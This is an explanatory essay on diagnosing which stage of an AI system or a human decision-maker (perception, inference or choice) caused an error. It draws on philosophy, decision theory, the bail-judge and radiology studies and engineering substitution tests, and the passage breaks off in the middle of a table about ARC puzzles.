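Nanay also limits the claim to the states that directly guide movement, such as a representation of how far away an apple is and how wide to open the hand. These can differ from what a person believes. In one demonstration, people wearing goggles that shift everything they see to the left throw a basketball to the left of the basket. With practice they learn to hit it, but when they take the goggles off, they miss again. On his account, they now see the basket where it is and have no false belief about its location, and only the state that guides the throw has the location wrong. A robot could have a similar fault if its map showed a cup in the right place while its arm still used a correction for a crooked camera that someone had since straightened.

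González de Prado Salas argues that unforeseen obstacles defeat Nanay's version as well. As a theory of what representations mean, it may fail. An investigator can often make do with the weaker principle, though, because engineers have already settled what the label "bag" is supposed to mean. Suppose a robot's labels are right 95% of the time. It passes objects safely 98% of the time when the label is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. After a collision,

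P(label wrong | collision) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.030 / 0.049 ≈ 61%

The collision has raised the probability that the label was wrong from 5% to 61%. If worn wheels meant that the robot passed safely only 80% of the time with a correct label, a collision would raise that probability to only about 14%. One failure can therefore be strong evidence against one representation, but how strong depends on how often the robot fails for other reasons.

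### Three kinds of move and the norms for each

Wilfrid Sellars kept the distinction between perception, inference and action without treating them as separate parts of the mind. In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), he compared using a language to playing a game with rules. We enter the language when we respond to what we perceive, for instance by saying "it's raining" when we see rain. We move within it when we infer something further, such as "the washing will get wet". We leave it when we act on what we have said or concluded, for instance by saying "I'll bring the washing in" and then doing so.

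Simonelli (2023), in *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist*, describes rules for perception, inference and action, which relate perceptual states to sentences, sentences to other sentences, and sentences to intentional actions. Some philosophers try to explain meaning using only the sentence-to-sentence rules. Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas in *Making It Explicit* (1994), is widely thought to rely on all three kinds.

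To make an error is then to break the rule for one kind of move. Someone who looks at a crouching person and says "there's a bag" has broken a rule of entry. If she says "there's a person" and concludes that nothing there can move, she has broken a rule of inference. If she says "I'll stop now" but keeps walking and hits the person, she has broken a rule of exit. Dewey's argument does not threaten this division, because whether her report was wrong does not depend on whether she was walking and turning her head when she made it.

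Sellars told a story about a tie seller, John, that shows the first kind of breach. John has just had electric lighting installed in his shop. He holds up a tie and says it is green. A friend takes him outside, where they both see that it is blue. John learns not to trust his first response under the new lamps. The next time, the tie still looks green to him, but he correctly says it is blue, because he has inferred its colour instead of observing it.

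Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves and transitions are. The problem is most obvious when people act without putting what they see or intend into words. A driver who brakes at a red light while chatting about her holiday may not have entered or left language in order to brake. We can describe her as if she had moved from "the light is red" to "I'll stop", but we would be supplying those sentences ourselves.

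In the story, the friend applies the norm. Brandom generalises this into what he calls scorekeeping, in which speakers track what they and others are committed to and what they are entitled to say. Someone who calls a tie red is committed to the tie being coloured, and others may ask how she knows. In *Analytic Pragmatism, Expressivism, and Modality*, Brandom (2014) treats both judgements and actions as commitments that make a person answerable to norms. Scorekeepers can also distinguish being wrong from being at fault. John was wrong when he first called the tie green, but he was not at fault, because he had no reason yet to distrust the lamps.

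It is less clear whether a machine can breach a norm in this sense. Iron reliably rusts when wet, and a trainer can teach a parrot to squawk "red" at red things. For Brandom, neither the iron nor the parrot makes a report, because neither understands what follows from something being wet or red. By that standard, a robot's object detector doesn't make reports either. Its output counts as a report only because engineers and other parts of the software use it as one, and the engineers decide when it is wrong.

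That is enough to locate errors, but where the error lies depends on the norm they choose. If they require only that the detector report every solid object in the robot's path, a detector that labels a person "bag" has still met that requirement, and the fault lies with whoever let the planner pass so close to unidentified objects.

Language models are a harder case because they can state what follows from a claim, answer a challenge and withdraw what they said. Whether or not this makes them participants in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, users can hold their sentences to its norms. A greater difficulty is that a breach of a norm may not reveal its cause. A model that acts against its written conclusion has broken a rule of exit, which governs the move from language to action, but the mistake may lie in a step it never wrote down.

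### Which stage erred in a single network?

Suppose an end-to-end driving network fails to brake for a pedestrian carrying a large box. No component of the network corresponds to perception, inference or choice of action, so one might conclude that the question of which stage failed has no answer.

Classifying errors by whether a system has separate programs would give too much weight to how engineers package software. In a car with separate perception and planning programs, the perception program might miss a pedestrian. If engineers then merged the two programs without changing any of the calculations, the car would make the same mistake for the same reason, so the error would still be perceptual.

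Dewey's fifth step suggests identifying a stage by the part it plays instead. He applied his account to the self-binding reaper, a machine that cuts grain and ties it into sheaves. We can call one of its movements a stimulus and the next a response if we regard the sequence as adapted to an end. He added that his point holds whether or not the machine really has that end.

We can make this precise by saying what should change when someone intervenes on a system's internal activity. Within a single cycle, from one camera image to one steering command, changing the representation should change the conclusion and, where it matters, the action. Changing the conclusion should be able to change the action but not the representation. Changing the chosen action should leave the other two unchanged. Restricting the test to one cycle deals with Dewey's circuit, because a different action changes the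 next image, not the current one.

This gives a way to tell a representation from a command. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity that is usually present when a pedestrian is standing at a certain spot, but was absent when the car failed to brake. They add the pattern in a simulator and the car now brakes. The pattern might represent the pedestrian, or it might simply be an instruction to brake. Adding it in other situations would separate the two:

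| Car's situation | If the pattern represents a pedestrian at the spot | If the pattern is a command to brake |
|---|---|---|
| Driving towards the spot | Brakes | Brakes |
| Driving away from the spot | Carries on | Brakes |
| Choosing between two lanes, one of which leads to the spot | Takes the other lane | Brakes in either lane |

A representation can guide different actions in different circumstances, unlike a command, which has much the same effect in all of them. If the pattern behaves as in the middle column, the network failed to represent the pedestrian, and "perception" is a meaningful answer even though no perception program exists. If the pattern was present during the failure but the car drove on, the error came later. If researchers can read a pattern but editing it changes nothing, as with the signal Zhang found in a vision-language model, the pattern plays none of these roles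 in the decision.

A weakness of this proposal is that an edit may create activity the network never produces by itself, and the car may then brake because the edit disrupted the network. If the edit has no effect, the result is also ambiguous, because the network may carry the same information along another route. So the test gives stronger evidence that a pattern plays a certain role than that no pattern does.

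Describing and directing may sometimes be inseparable. Ruth Millikan argued in 1995 that simple animal signals often do both at once. A hen's food call, for example, indicates where the food is and directs her chicks to come. Millikan named such signals *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A network trained only to copy human steering might likewise develop a single pattern for everything drivers avoid, including children, cyclists and wet cement.

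If that pattern was absent when the car approached the pedestrian with the box, we could say either that the network failed to recognise something to avoid or that it failed to choose to avoid it. If no intervention changes one without the other, there is no further fact about which failure occurred, just as there may be no fact about what the frog's state means. An investigator could still check that the pedestrian was clearly visible in the camera image and that the car followed the network's steering command. That would rule out the camera and the steering gear, leaving the network's training to repair.

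## Why behaviour alone does not locate the error

Investigators often have only a record of what a system did, because they cannot read or edit its internal activity. That record may fit errors at several stages equally well, as a simple braking decision shows.

A car approaches a person standing at the kerb. If the person steps out, the car will hit them unless it brakes. Braking costs 1 unit, for the delay and discomfort, and hitting the person costs *H* units. If *p* is the probability that the person steps out, the expected cost of driving on is *p* × *H*, so the car should brake if

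p × H > 1

*p* is 0.25 on the available evidence, and *H* should be 100. The expected loss from driving on is therefore 25, but the car drives on.

Perhaps the software underestimated the risk and put *p* at 0.005. With *H* at 100, it calculated an expected loss of 0.5, and driving on was sensible given that forecast. The error was in representation if the software failed to detect the person, or in inference if it detected them but wrongly predicted that they would stay put.

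The software may instead have estimated the risk correctly but undervalued the harm, with *p* at 0.25 and *H* at 2. The expected harm is again 0.5, but the error is now one of choice. A third possibility is that the software had both numbers right, calculated 25 and concluded that it should brake, but drove on because a fault kept the conclusion from affecting the action.

Making collisions more harmful in the simulator does not distinguish the car that underestimates the risk from the car that undervalues the harm. If a collision does three times as much harm, both cars calculate an expected harm of 1.5 and brake. For any factor *k*, both calculate 0.5*k*, so they start braking at the same value of *k*. Changing the penalty for braking does not distinguish them either, because both compare it with 0.5.

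If the stakes tripled, the car that fails to act on its conclusion would still drive on, provided that its fault persisted. A car that estimated *p* at 0.0005 would also drive on, because it would not brake until the stakes had risen twentyfold.

To separate risk from harm, the engineer needs a decision that depends on only one of them. Suppose the simulator offers each car a bet that costs 1 unit and pays 10 if the person steps out. The bet is worth taking if 10*p* is more than 1, whatever the value of *H*.

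| | Underestimates the risk | Undervalues the harm | Ignores its conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in its software | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cost of a collision in its software | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| Expected cost of driving on | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Original situation | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| Harm of a collision tripled | Brakes | Brakes | Drives on |
| Offered the bet | Declines | Accepts | Accepts |

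Few cars can take bets, but an engineer can tell the three apart without a bet if the car's log shows the forecast and the expected loss.

### Belief, desire and meaning

Philosophers face the same problem when they explain what people do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson held that we explain an action by pairing a belief with a desire, which he called a "primary reason". A driver who speeds past a school may believe the children have gone home, or she may not care much whether she endangers them.

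We could ask her, but we would have to interpret her answer. If she says "the road was clear", she may have believed that there were no children nearby, or she may have meant only that there were no cars. We need to know what she believed to work out what she meant, and vice versa. Davidson argued in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* that we cannot analyse belief, desire or meaning in terms of the other two. An interpreter has to work out all three together.

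He thought this was possible because thought, desire, speech and action are subject to norms. *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* explains that these norms give a person's attitudes a structure that limits which interpretations are correct. For example, we assume that the driver's beliefs are mostly consistent and that she usually does what she thinks best.

Assuming that someone acted rationally is less helpful when we want to know where they went wrong, because we can often make an action look rational by attributing another false belief to them. Brandom made a similar complaint about success semantics. A car's log also needs interpretation. The entry "0.25" could be the probability that a pedestrian steps out within a second, or at any time before the car has passed.

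### When money is worth more in a drought

Decision theory has a mathematical version of the problem. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive a person's probabilities from her choices between bets, but the method depends on prizes being worth the same to her whatever happens. A farmer who buys a ticket that pays £100 if there is a drought may think a drought likely, or she may think it unlikely but expect to need the money badly if one comes.

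If the value of a prize depends on the *state* of the world, such as drought or rain, the expected utility of an act is

EU = Σₛ p(s) × u(s, x)

where *p(s)* is the probability of state *s* and *u(s, x)* is the value of getting *x* in that state. We can divide a state's probability by any positive number and multiply all the values in that state by the same number without changing the total. We can choose these numbers so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. The person would make exactly the same choices with either set of probabilities.

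This undermines the bet in the braking example. A car that puts *p* at 0.005 will accept the bet if every gain and loss counts 50 times as much to it when the person steps out and about three-quarters as much when they do not. The prize is then worth 0.005 × 50 × 10 = 2.5 to it, the same as for a car that puts *p* at 0.25. So we can infer the probability from the bet only if we already know that a unit is worth the same to the car in both states.

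One solution is to collect a second kind of preference. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), which generalises a result by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, also considers preferences between lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize. We might ask the farmer to compare a 10% chance of "drought and £100" with a 20% chance of "rain and £100". We give her the probabilities, so her answer depends on how much the money is worth to her in each state. If the two kinds of preference agree within each state and meet some standard conditions, they determine her probabilities over a set of states.

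Some similar methods do not work. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), an earlier system by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind does not guarantee a unique probability because it relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability. The extra preferences are also hypothetical, because nobody can offer a farmer a real choice between drought and rain. An engineer can set the probability in a simulator, but this helps only if the car's software uses that probability instead of its own forecast.

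### Any goal can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They assume that the observer already knows an agent's entire *policy*, which is what it would do in every situation, so no further experiment on its behaviour could help. They then divide the agent into a *reward function R*, which scores each action in each situation according to the agent's goals, and a *planner P*, which turns a reward function into a policy. An explanation fits the policy π if

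P(R) = π

The planner covers everything between the goals and the behaviour, so a forecast that is too low and a conclusion that the car does not act on would both count as faulty planning.

For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed policy π. We can prove this by defining a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. With such a planner, the car that drove on would have done so whether it aimed to protect pedestrians, aimed to hit them, or had no goal at all.

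Such a planner seems contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. By this measure, three contrived explanations are among the simplest:

- The agent has no goals, and its planner always produces π.
- The agent's only goal in each situation is to do what it in fact does, and it plans perfectly.
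- The agent's only goal in each situation is to avoid doing what it in fact does, and it always picks the action that scores worst.

The proof compares program lengths. We can recover the policy from any explanation that fits by running the planner on the reward function, so an explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each contrived explanation adds only a few lines to that program, so it is close to the minimum length.

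Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not even tell us whether the agent is for or against something. If we take the correct explanation of a car that avoids people, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs again before it plans, the two reversals cancel out. Under the new explanation, the car aims to hit people but plans so badly that it always avoids them. This explanation predicts the same behaviour and takes only slightly more code to write down.

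What counts as "slightly" depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct explanation is a single character. The theorem therefore applies to languages that can express operations such as reversing a sign in a short program. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't remove the problem.

They also believe that any reasonable explanation of a human is much more complex than the contrived ones, but this is a conjecture. They argue that a reasonable explanation would have to account for the size of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer goals from behaviour. The reversed explanation is a problem whether or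 not the conjecture is true.

To avoid the result, an observer must make assumptions about the agent's goals or planning that behaviour alone cannot justify. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. A common one is that the agent usually chooses well and errs at random. This fails when the agent keeps making the same mistake, because the observer then takes the mistake for a preference. The Generative Error Model relies on a similar assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about who is being irrational.

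Engineers can often do without some of these assumptions because they can look inside the system. If the car's settings contain *H* = 100 and its planner reads that value, they can rule out that it undervalues the harm. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the benefit of looking inside with a poker player, Alice, who calls a confident bet from Bob when only one other hand can beat hers. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand.

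They then write Alice's decision as two short programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who can read the program knows what she wants, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that, but a trained network's variables have no labels.

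### When decisions do reveal mistaken predictions

Judges in New York City decide whether to release defendants before trial, partly by predicting who will fail to appear in court. If a judge releases someone who then fails to appear, she may have underestimated the risk, or she may consider it worse to jail someone who would have appeared than to release someone who would not. She may also have learned something in the courtroom that is not in the data. And if she jails a defendant, nobody finds out whether he would have appeared. Even so, fairly modest assumptions are sometimes enough to find errors in a record of decisions.

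*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) shows that researchers need two assumptions to detect such mistakes. The first, an *exclusion restriction*, is that some recorded characteristics affect the judge's predictions but not how much she minds each kind of error. For example, she may be more lenient towards young defendants in general, but treat missed court dates only as evidence of risk. The second is a limit on how many of the jailed defendants could have failed to appear if released. Without both, some combination of preferences and private information can justify almost any pattern of decisions.

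Researchers can find an upper limit on a group's failure-to-appear rate by comparing judges, because New York assigns cases to them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 92% of defendants with no earlier missed court dates and jails the other 8%. The defendants she releases who then fail to appear make up 8% of the whole group. If everyone she jailed would also have failed to appear, the group's rate would be 16%, so that is the upper limit.

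A stricter judge sees similar defendants and jails 40% of them. The defendants she releases who fail to appear make up 6% of the group. Among those she jails, the failure rate is therefore at most

(0.16 − 0.06) / 0.40 = 25%

Suppose she also releases some defendants of the same age who have missed many court dates, and 40% of them fail to appear. If she predicted accurately and applied one threshold to everyone of that age, the average risk would be at most the threshold among those she released and at least the threshold among those she jailed. The threshold would then have to be at least 40% and at most 25%, which is impossible. However she weighs jailing people against missed court dates, and whatever private information she has, these decisions are inconsistent with accurate predictions.

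Rambachan applied this test to New York judges' decisions from 2008 to 2013 and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear. The version published in 2024 gives the same figure for mistakes about the risk of misconduct. The mistakes mainly involved defendants with a very high or very low predicted risk, whom the judges treated too much alike.

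Knowing where the mistakes were also helped show which decisions to hand to an algorithm. Rambachan estimates that using an algorithm only for those extreme cases could improve the outcome by up to 20%, on a measure that counts both missed court dates and jailings and assumes the worst about the missing data. Replacing the judges completely could make the outcome up to 25% worse, depending on how missed court dates are weighted against jailings.

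The 20% is a lower bound, so the other judges may also have made prediction errors. A judge can also fail the test because she has stronger feelings about defendants who have missed court before, which would make the exclusion restriction false. A judge who predicted accurately but did not act on her predictions would fail too, like the car that does not act on its conclusion.

A real prediction mistake could still have more than one source. *Man and machine* (2026) explains that judges may respond to irrelevant details of a hearing or combine the relevant information badly. The data can also be wrong or incomplete. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined hearing records for a sample of decisions in Harris County, Texas, that its data could not explain. In every case, the explanation was an error in a form or in data entry, a charge from outside the county, or a detail that the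 judge mentioned but the dataset lacked.

The same reasoning works for the car. Suppose it drives at the same speed at dusk and by day, and that 25% of the people it drives past at dusk step out, compared with 5% of the people it brakes for by day. Driving on at dusk makes sense only if *H* is at most 4, and braking by day only if *H* is at least 20. If the light doesn't affect how bad a collision would be, no value of *H* explains both decisions, so the car is either misjudging the risk or failing to act on its forecasts. Missing data are also less of a problem here, because the camera usually shows whether a person stepped out even when the car braked.

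### Separating sensing, inference and selection

In a laboratory, researchers can set the goal and control the evidence. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, used this control to divide the errors in people's choices among sensing, inference and response selection. *Noise in Cognition* describes the design. Participants saw striped patches whose tilt gave uncertain evidence about the correct answer, and had to combine the evidence from all the patches. The researchers varied the number of patches and the number of possible answers.

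One study showed people a series of tilted patches and compared their choices with those of an ideal observer with three kinds of random error added. Sensory error changes the perceived tilt of a patch, and so affects the evidence for every answer at once. Inference error is added separately to each answer's running total of evidence with every patch, so it grows with the length of the series. Selection error affects each total only once, at the end, so the length of the series does not change it.

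Drugowitsch and colleagues found that sensory error and response selection could not explain the results alone. Faulty inference caused most of the shortfall, mainly because people combined the evidence imprecisely and less because of consistent bias. *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, by Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart, reports a later experiment in which participants were right 76.9% of the time, while optimal inference would have achieved 87.0%. The optimal figure allowed for sensory errors, so the gap of about 10 points arose after perception.

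These results do not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the researchers assumed that participants were trying to answer correctly and that errors at each stage took a particular form. If people consistently use a wrong rule, their errors can look random. *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) argues that much of the variation in behaviour that scientists attribute to noise in the brain comes from such poor inference. *Optimal inference with suboptimal models* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) adds that someone can reason perfectly from unusual prior beliefs and still behave badly. The car that put *p* at 0.005 may have calculated correctly from a false assumption that people at the kerb rarely step out.

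Engineers can run the equivalent experiment on an AI system with fewer assumptions. They can check directly whether an error is random by fixing the software's random settings and repeating the run. They can then give the system 2, 8 or 32 sensor reports about the same event and record how it reads each one. If it reads the reports correctly but its conclusions get worse as the number of reports grows, the fault is in how it combines them.

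### Where radiologists looked

Researchers can also take measurements while a decision is in progress. In 1978, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody published a study that tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for nodules, small spots that can be cancer. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains how the researchers used the recordings to sort the misses into three kinds of error. In a search error, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In a recognition error, she looked at it only briefly. In a decision error, she looked at it for longer but did not report it.

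*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that the dividing line was 600 milliseconds of looking within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. It also gives the shares below. The last column lists the records that would distinguish similar errors in an automated car that fails to brake for a person.

| Error | What the eye tracker recorded | Share of misses | Equivalent record in a car |
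|---|---|---|---|
| Search | No look at the nodule | About 30% | No sensor covered the person, or the software skipped that part of the image |
| Recognition | A look shorter than 600 ms | About 25% | The image showed the person, but the detector did not report them |
| Decision | A look longer than 600 ms | About 45% | The software tracked the person, but the car did not brake |

A record of the missed nodules would not have shown that the radiologists had looked at about 70% of them. To reduce these misses, a hospital would do better to improve how radiologists interpret what they see than to train them only to search more thoroughly.

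The line between recognition and decision errors is less certain. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that using a single time limit may misclassify errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. Engineers would face a similar problem if a detector rated an object 40% likely to be a person and the software ignored anything below 50%. They could attribute the miss to poor recognition or to a badly chosen threshold.

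The share of errors at each stage also depends on the kind of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that decision errors made up a relatively small share of misses when radiologists looked for lung cancer in CT scans, which show the body in slices. In a virtual fly-through of the colon, most errors were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. Changing a car's cameras may therefore change the stages at which its errors occur.

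Even when researchers correctly identify a decision error, the ambiguity in the braking example remains. A radiologist who looks at a nodule for two seconds and does not report it may think it is harmless, or she may think there is a 10% chance of cancer and that this is too low to justify more tests. As with ChatGPT Health, researchers could separate the two by asking for the probability as well as the decision. In a car, engineers would record the forecast, the penalty assigned to a collision and the decision as separate entries. An end-to-end network may have no such entries, so researchers would have to probe and edit its activations.

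## Replacing one stage at a time with a correct answer

Engineers who can read a stage's output can often overwrite it too. In a *substitution test*, they replace one stage's output with a correct one, rerun the rest of the system and see whether the failure disappears. If a delivery robot hit a person it had labelled "bag", they could replay the scene in a simulator, change the label to "person" and see whether the robot stops.

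Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a handbook for engineers, gives a procedure for systems whose parts run one after another. For a robot with separate outputs for representation, inference and choice, it works like this:

1. Run the robot on a case that it gets wrong, and keep the output of each stage.
2. Replace the representation with one that a person has checked against the real scene, and run inference and choice again. If the robot now acts correctly, attribute the failure to representation.
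3. If it still fails, replace the conclusion with the correct one and run choice again. If the robot now acts correctly, attribute the failure to inference.
4. If it still fails, attribute the failure to choice.
5. Repeat this for a large sample of failures, and record how many of them each replacement fixes.

The procedure assumes that the robot properly carried out the action it chose, so investigators have to rule out a failed execution first.

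Ng's main example is a program that decides whether a photo shows a Siamese cat. One part finds the cat and crops the photo around it, and another identifies the breed. If the crop contains only rocks, the error is in the cropping. The cause is less clear when the crop is merely poor and the classifier gets the breed wrong, but a skilled person might still have recognised it. In that case, Ng draws the crop by hand and runs the classifier again. If it now succeeds, he attributes the error to the cropping. This gives each failure a single cause, but the choice is partly a convention, because a better classifier would also have fixed this case and the test doesn't include one.

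Engineers would learn nothing from replacing the last stage's output with the correct action, because that would always fix the error. They therefore attribute an error to the last stage if correcting the earlier stages doesn't fix it, which can be wrong. Ng imagines a car in which one program detects other cars, another detects pedestrians, and a planner draws a path from their outputs. The planner also needs the lane markings, but neither program reports them. Correcting the position of every car and pedestrian would not fix the path, so engineers following this procedure would attribute the error to the planner, even though it lacked information it needed.

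To catch this, Ng compares each part with a person who gets the same input. If people who see only the two lists of positions plan no better than the software, but people who see the camera image plan much better, the planner is doing as well as it can with its input. The error is one of representation, because the camera captured the lane markings but the software never passed them to the planner.

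People can also take over a stage. Parikh and Zitnick (2011), in *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, studied software that found people in photos by detecting heads, torsos and limbs, checking whether they were arranged like a body, and removing duplicate detections. They had crowd workers do some of these steps instead. For part detection, ten workers labelled each small patch of a photo. The patches were shown in random order, so workers could not use the rest of the photo. The software then used the workers' labels to carry out the remaining steps.

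On the harder of two photo collections, the complete software had an average precision of 0.46, where 1 means finding everyone with no false alarms. Having people label the parts raised the score by up to 0.24. Having them remove the duplicates, with the whole image in view, raised it by up to 0.15. Having them judge how the parts were arranged made no consistent difference. Parikh and Zitnick concluded that part detection was the weakest step. All of these steps belong to perception, so a substitution test can also narrow down the source of an error within one stage.

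Their study also shows how a replacement can mislead. In some photos the workers labelled the body parts almost perfectly, but the software still failed to find the person. The workers had not been asked to tell left arms from right arms, and the software that checked the arrangement of the parts needed that distinction. A replacement has to be correct and in the form that the next step requires, or that step will look faulty.

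### Testing the search and the scoring

Many systems choose by giving each option a score and searching for the option with the highest one. When such a system chooses badly, Ng has a test that requires no rerun. Suppose someone says "I love machine learning" and a speech recogniser writes "I love robots". The engineer asks the recogniser to score both sentences:

score(correct sentence) > score(sentence written) → the search is at fault

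score(correct sentence) ≤ score(sentence written) → the scoring is at fault

There are far too many possible sentences to score them all, so the search may have missed the better one.

The comparison needs only a better answer, not the best possible one. Ng applies it to a helicopter that has learned to land with its engine off but lands more roughly than a human pilot. If the reward function scores the pilot's landing higher, the learning algorithm failed to find a higher-scoring landing. Otherwise, the engineers have to change the reward function.

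If a delivery robot drives on when it should have braked, comparing its scores for the two actions would show whether it ranked them wrongly or failed to select the one it ranked first. A wrong ranking could still come from a bad forecast or from giving too little weight to injury.

Ng points out that if the scoring causes 95% of the errors, improving the search can remove only about 5% of them. It may remove fewer. Suppose a speaker says "I love machine learning" and the recogniser writes "I love robots". It scores the correct sentence 0.3 and its own output 0.2, so the test counts this as a search error. But if it scores "I love machines earning" 0.4, a perfect search would return that sentence, which is also wrong. An engineer can check for this by running a much wider search on the same recording.

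### Why the gains do not add up

It is tempting to read the gain from each replacement as that stage's share of the problem. Suppose a robot completes 60 of 100 test runs safely. Its engineers correct perception, inference or both, and run the tests again:

| | Inference as built | Perfect inference |
|---|---|---|
| Perception as built | 60% | 62% |
| Perfect perception | 75% | 95% |

"Perfect inference" here means drawing the right conclusion from whatever the perception software supplies. If the engineers instead inserted the conclusion that was true of the real scene, they would also correct the perception mistakes, and the 62% would rise to 95%.

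Correcting perception adds 15 points if the engineers do it first (75 − 60) and 33 points if they have already corrected inference (95 − 62). Correcting inference adds 2 points if they do it first (62 − 60) and 20 if they do it second (95 − 75). Correcting both stages adds 35 points, which is more than the sum of the gains from correcting each one alone (15 + 2 = 17).

The difference comes from runs that contain both errors. Of the 35 runs the engineers can fix, at most 17 needed only one correction, assuming no correction makes a successful run fail. In the other 18 or more, the robot misread the scene and would have reasoned badly even if it had read it correctly.

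In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed to it. Each person's share, now called the *Shapley value*, is what they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the group could have formed. For the robot, this gives

perception: ½ × [(75 − 60) + (95 − 62)] = ½ × (15 + 33) = 24 points

inference: ½ × [(62 − 60) + (95 − 75)] = ½ × (2 + 20) = 11 points

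These shares add up to the full 35 points. In effect, each stage gets half the credit for the runs that needed both corrections. Three stages can be corrected in six orders, and the engineers have to test eight versions of the system, from no corrections to all three.

Ng's procedure corrects the stages in only one order. It would attribute 15 of the 40 failures to perception, 20 to inference and the last 5 to choice, because a run that needs both perception and inference corrected is attributed to the stage that engineers correct second. Inference would look like the biggest problem, even though correcting it alone would fix only two runs. Ng notes that swapping two parts that don't depend on each other, such as the car and pedestrian detectors, may change the results slightly, and he considers either result a good guide. That is reasonable when few failures contain two errors, but in this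 example, which stage looks worse depends on the order.

The right number to use depends on what the engineers plan to do. If they can improve only one stage, they should compare the gains from fixing each stage alone, 15 points and 2 points. If they have already fixed inference, they can expect up to 33 points from perception. The Shapley value divides the credit fairly, but no single repair to this robot would gain 24 points.

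Parikh and Zitnick acknowledge that their analysis leaves out such dependencies. They write that the worse the software is at detecting body parts, the more the arrangement of the parts could matter.

### Errors that cancel

A correct replacement can even make a system worse. Suppose a robot needs two metres to stop. Its detector reports every object as half a metre closer than it is, and its planner waits until an object seems to be 1.5 metres away before braking. The two errors cancel out, so the robot brakes at a true distance of two metres and stops just in time. If engineers correct only the detector, the robot will brake at 1.5 metres and hit people.

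In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues found errors of this kind in a system that captions photos. A detector listed words for the objects and activities in a photo. A language model, which had no access to the photo, turned the list into 500 possible captions. A reranker then chose the caption that best fitted the photo.

Crowd workers corrected the output of each part for 1,000 photos. When they removed ungrammatical or implausible captions from the language model's output, they did so without seeing the photo, so they were judging the language model by its own input. Workers also rated the final captions:

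| Part corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 points |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 points |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 points |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 points |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most. Replacing the reranker produced a large gain, but this doesn't mean that most errors began there. The workers who replaced it could see the photo and chose from its ten best captions, so they could make up for mistakes in earlier stages whenever one of the ten was good, which was true of 80.8% of the photos.

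The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything, so the interactions between the parts nearly cancelled out on average. But correcting one part could still make an individual caption worse. In a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After the workers corrected the list, the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses, so it wrote about a person instead.

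Correcting only the activities in the detector's lists lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. The drop is small enough to be chance, but Nushi and colleagues give a plausible reason for it. The language model could not always write a sensible caption with the corrected words and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office". An engineer who saw only the final score might conclude that the detector was already good at activities, when the language model couldn't use better information. Correcting both parts together would show whether the detector's errors matter.

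Sometimes several stages contribute to the same error. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the photo, a mistake that any one of three stages could have prevented. The detector had output the word with a low score, the language model had used it in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score.

### Describing visual puzzles in words

Researchers have used a version of the substitution test to find out whether models fail visual puzzles because of poor reasoning or poor perception. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that the models they tested failed mostly because they misread the images, even though many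 people treat ARC scores as a measure of reasoning.

The experiment used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a smaller version of ARC. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver must decide which of two groups a line drawing belongs to, and in ACRE, which combinations of objects will make a board light up. In the ordinary condition, the model solving the puzzle received all its images at once. In the other condition, a model first described each image separately, and the solver received these descriptions along with the images. Since the describing model saw only one image at a time, it couldn't work out the rule by comparing images and include it in a description.

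When the same model wrote the descriptions and solved the puzzles, its success rate rose by 11 to 13 points:

| Puzzles | Model | Without descriptions | With its own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
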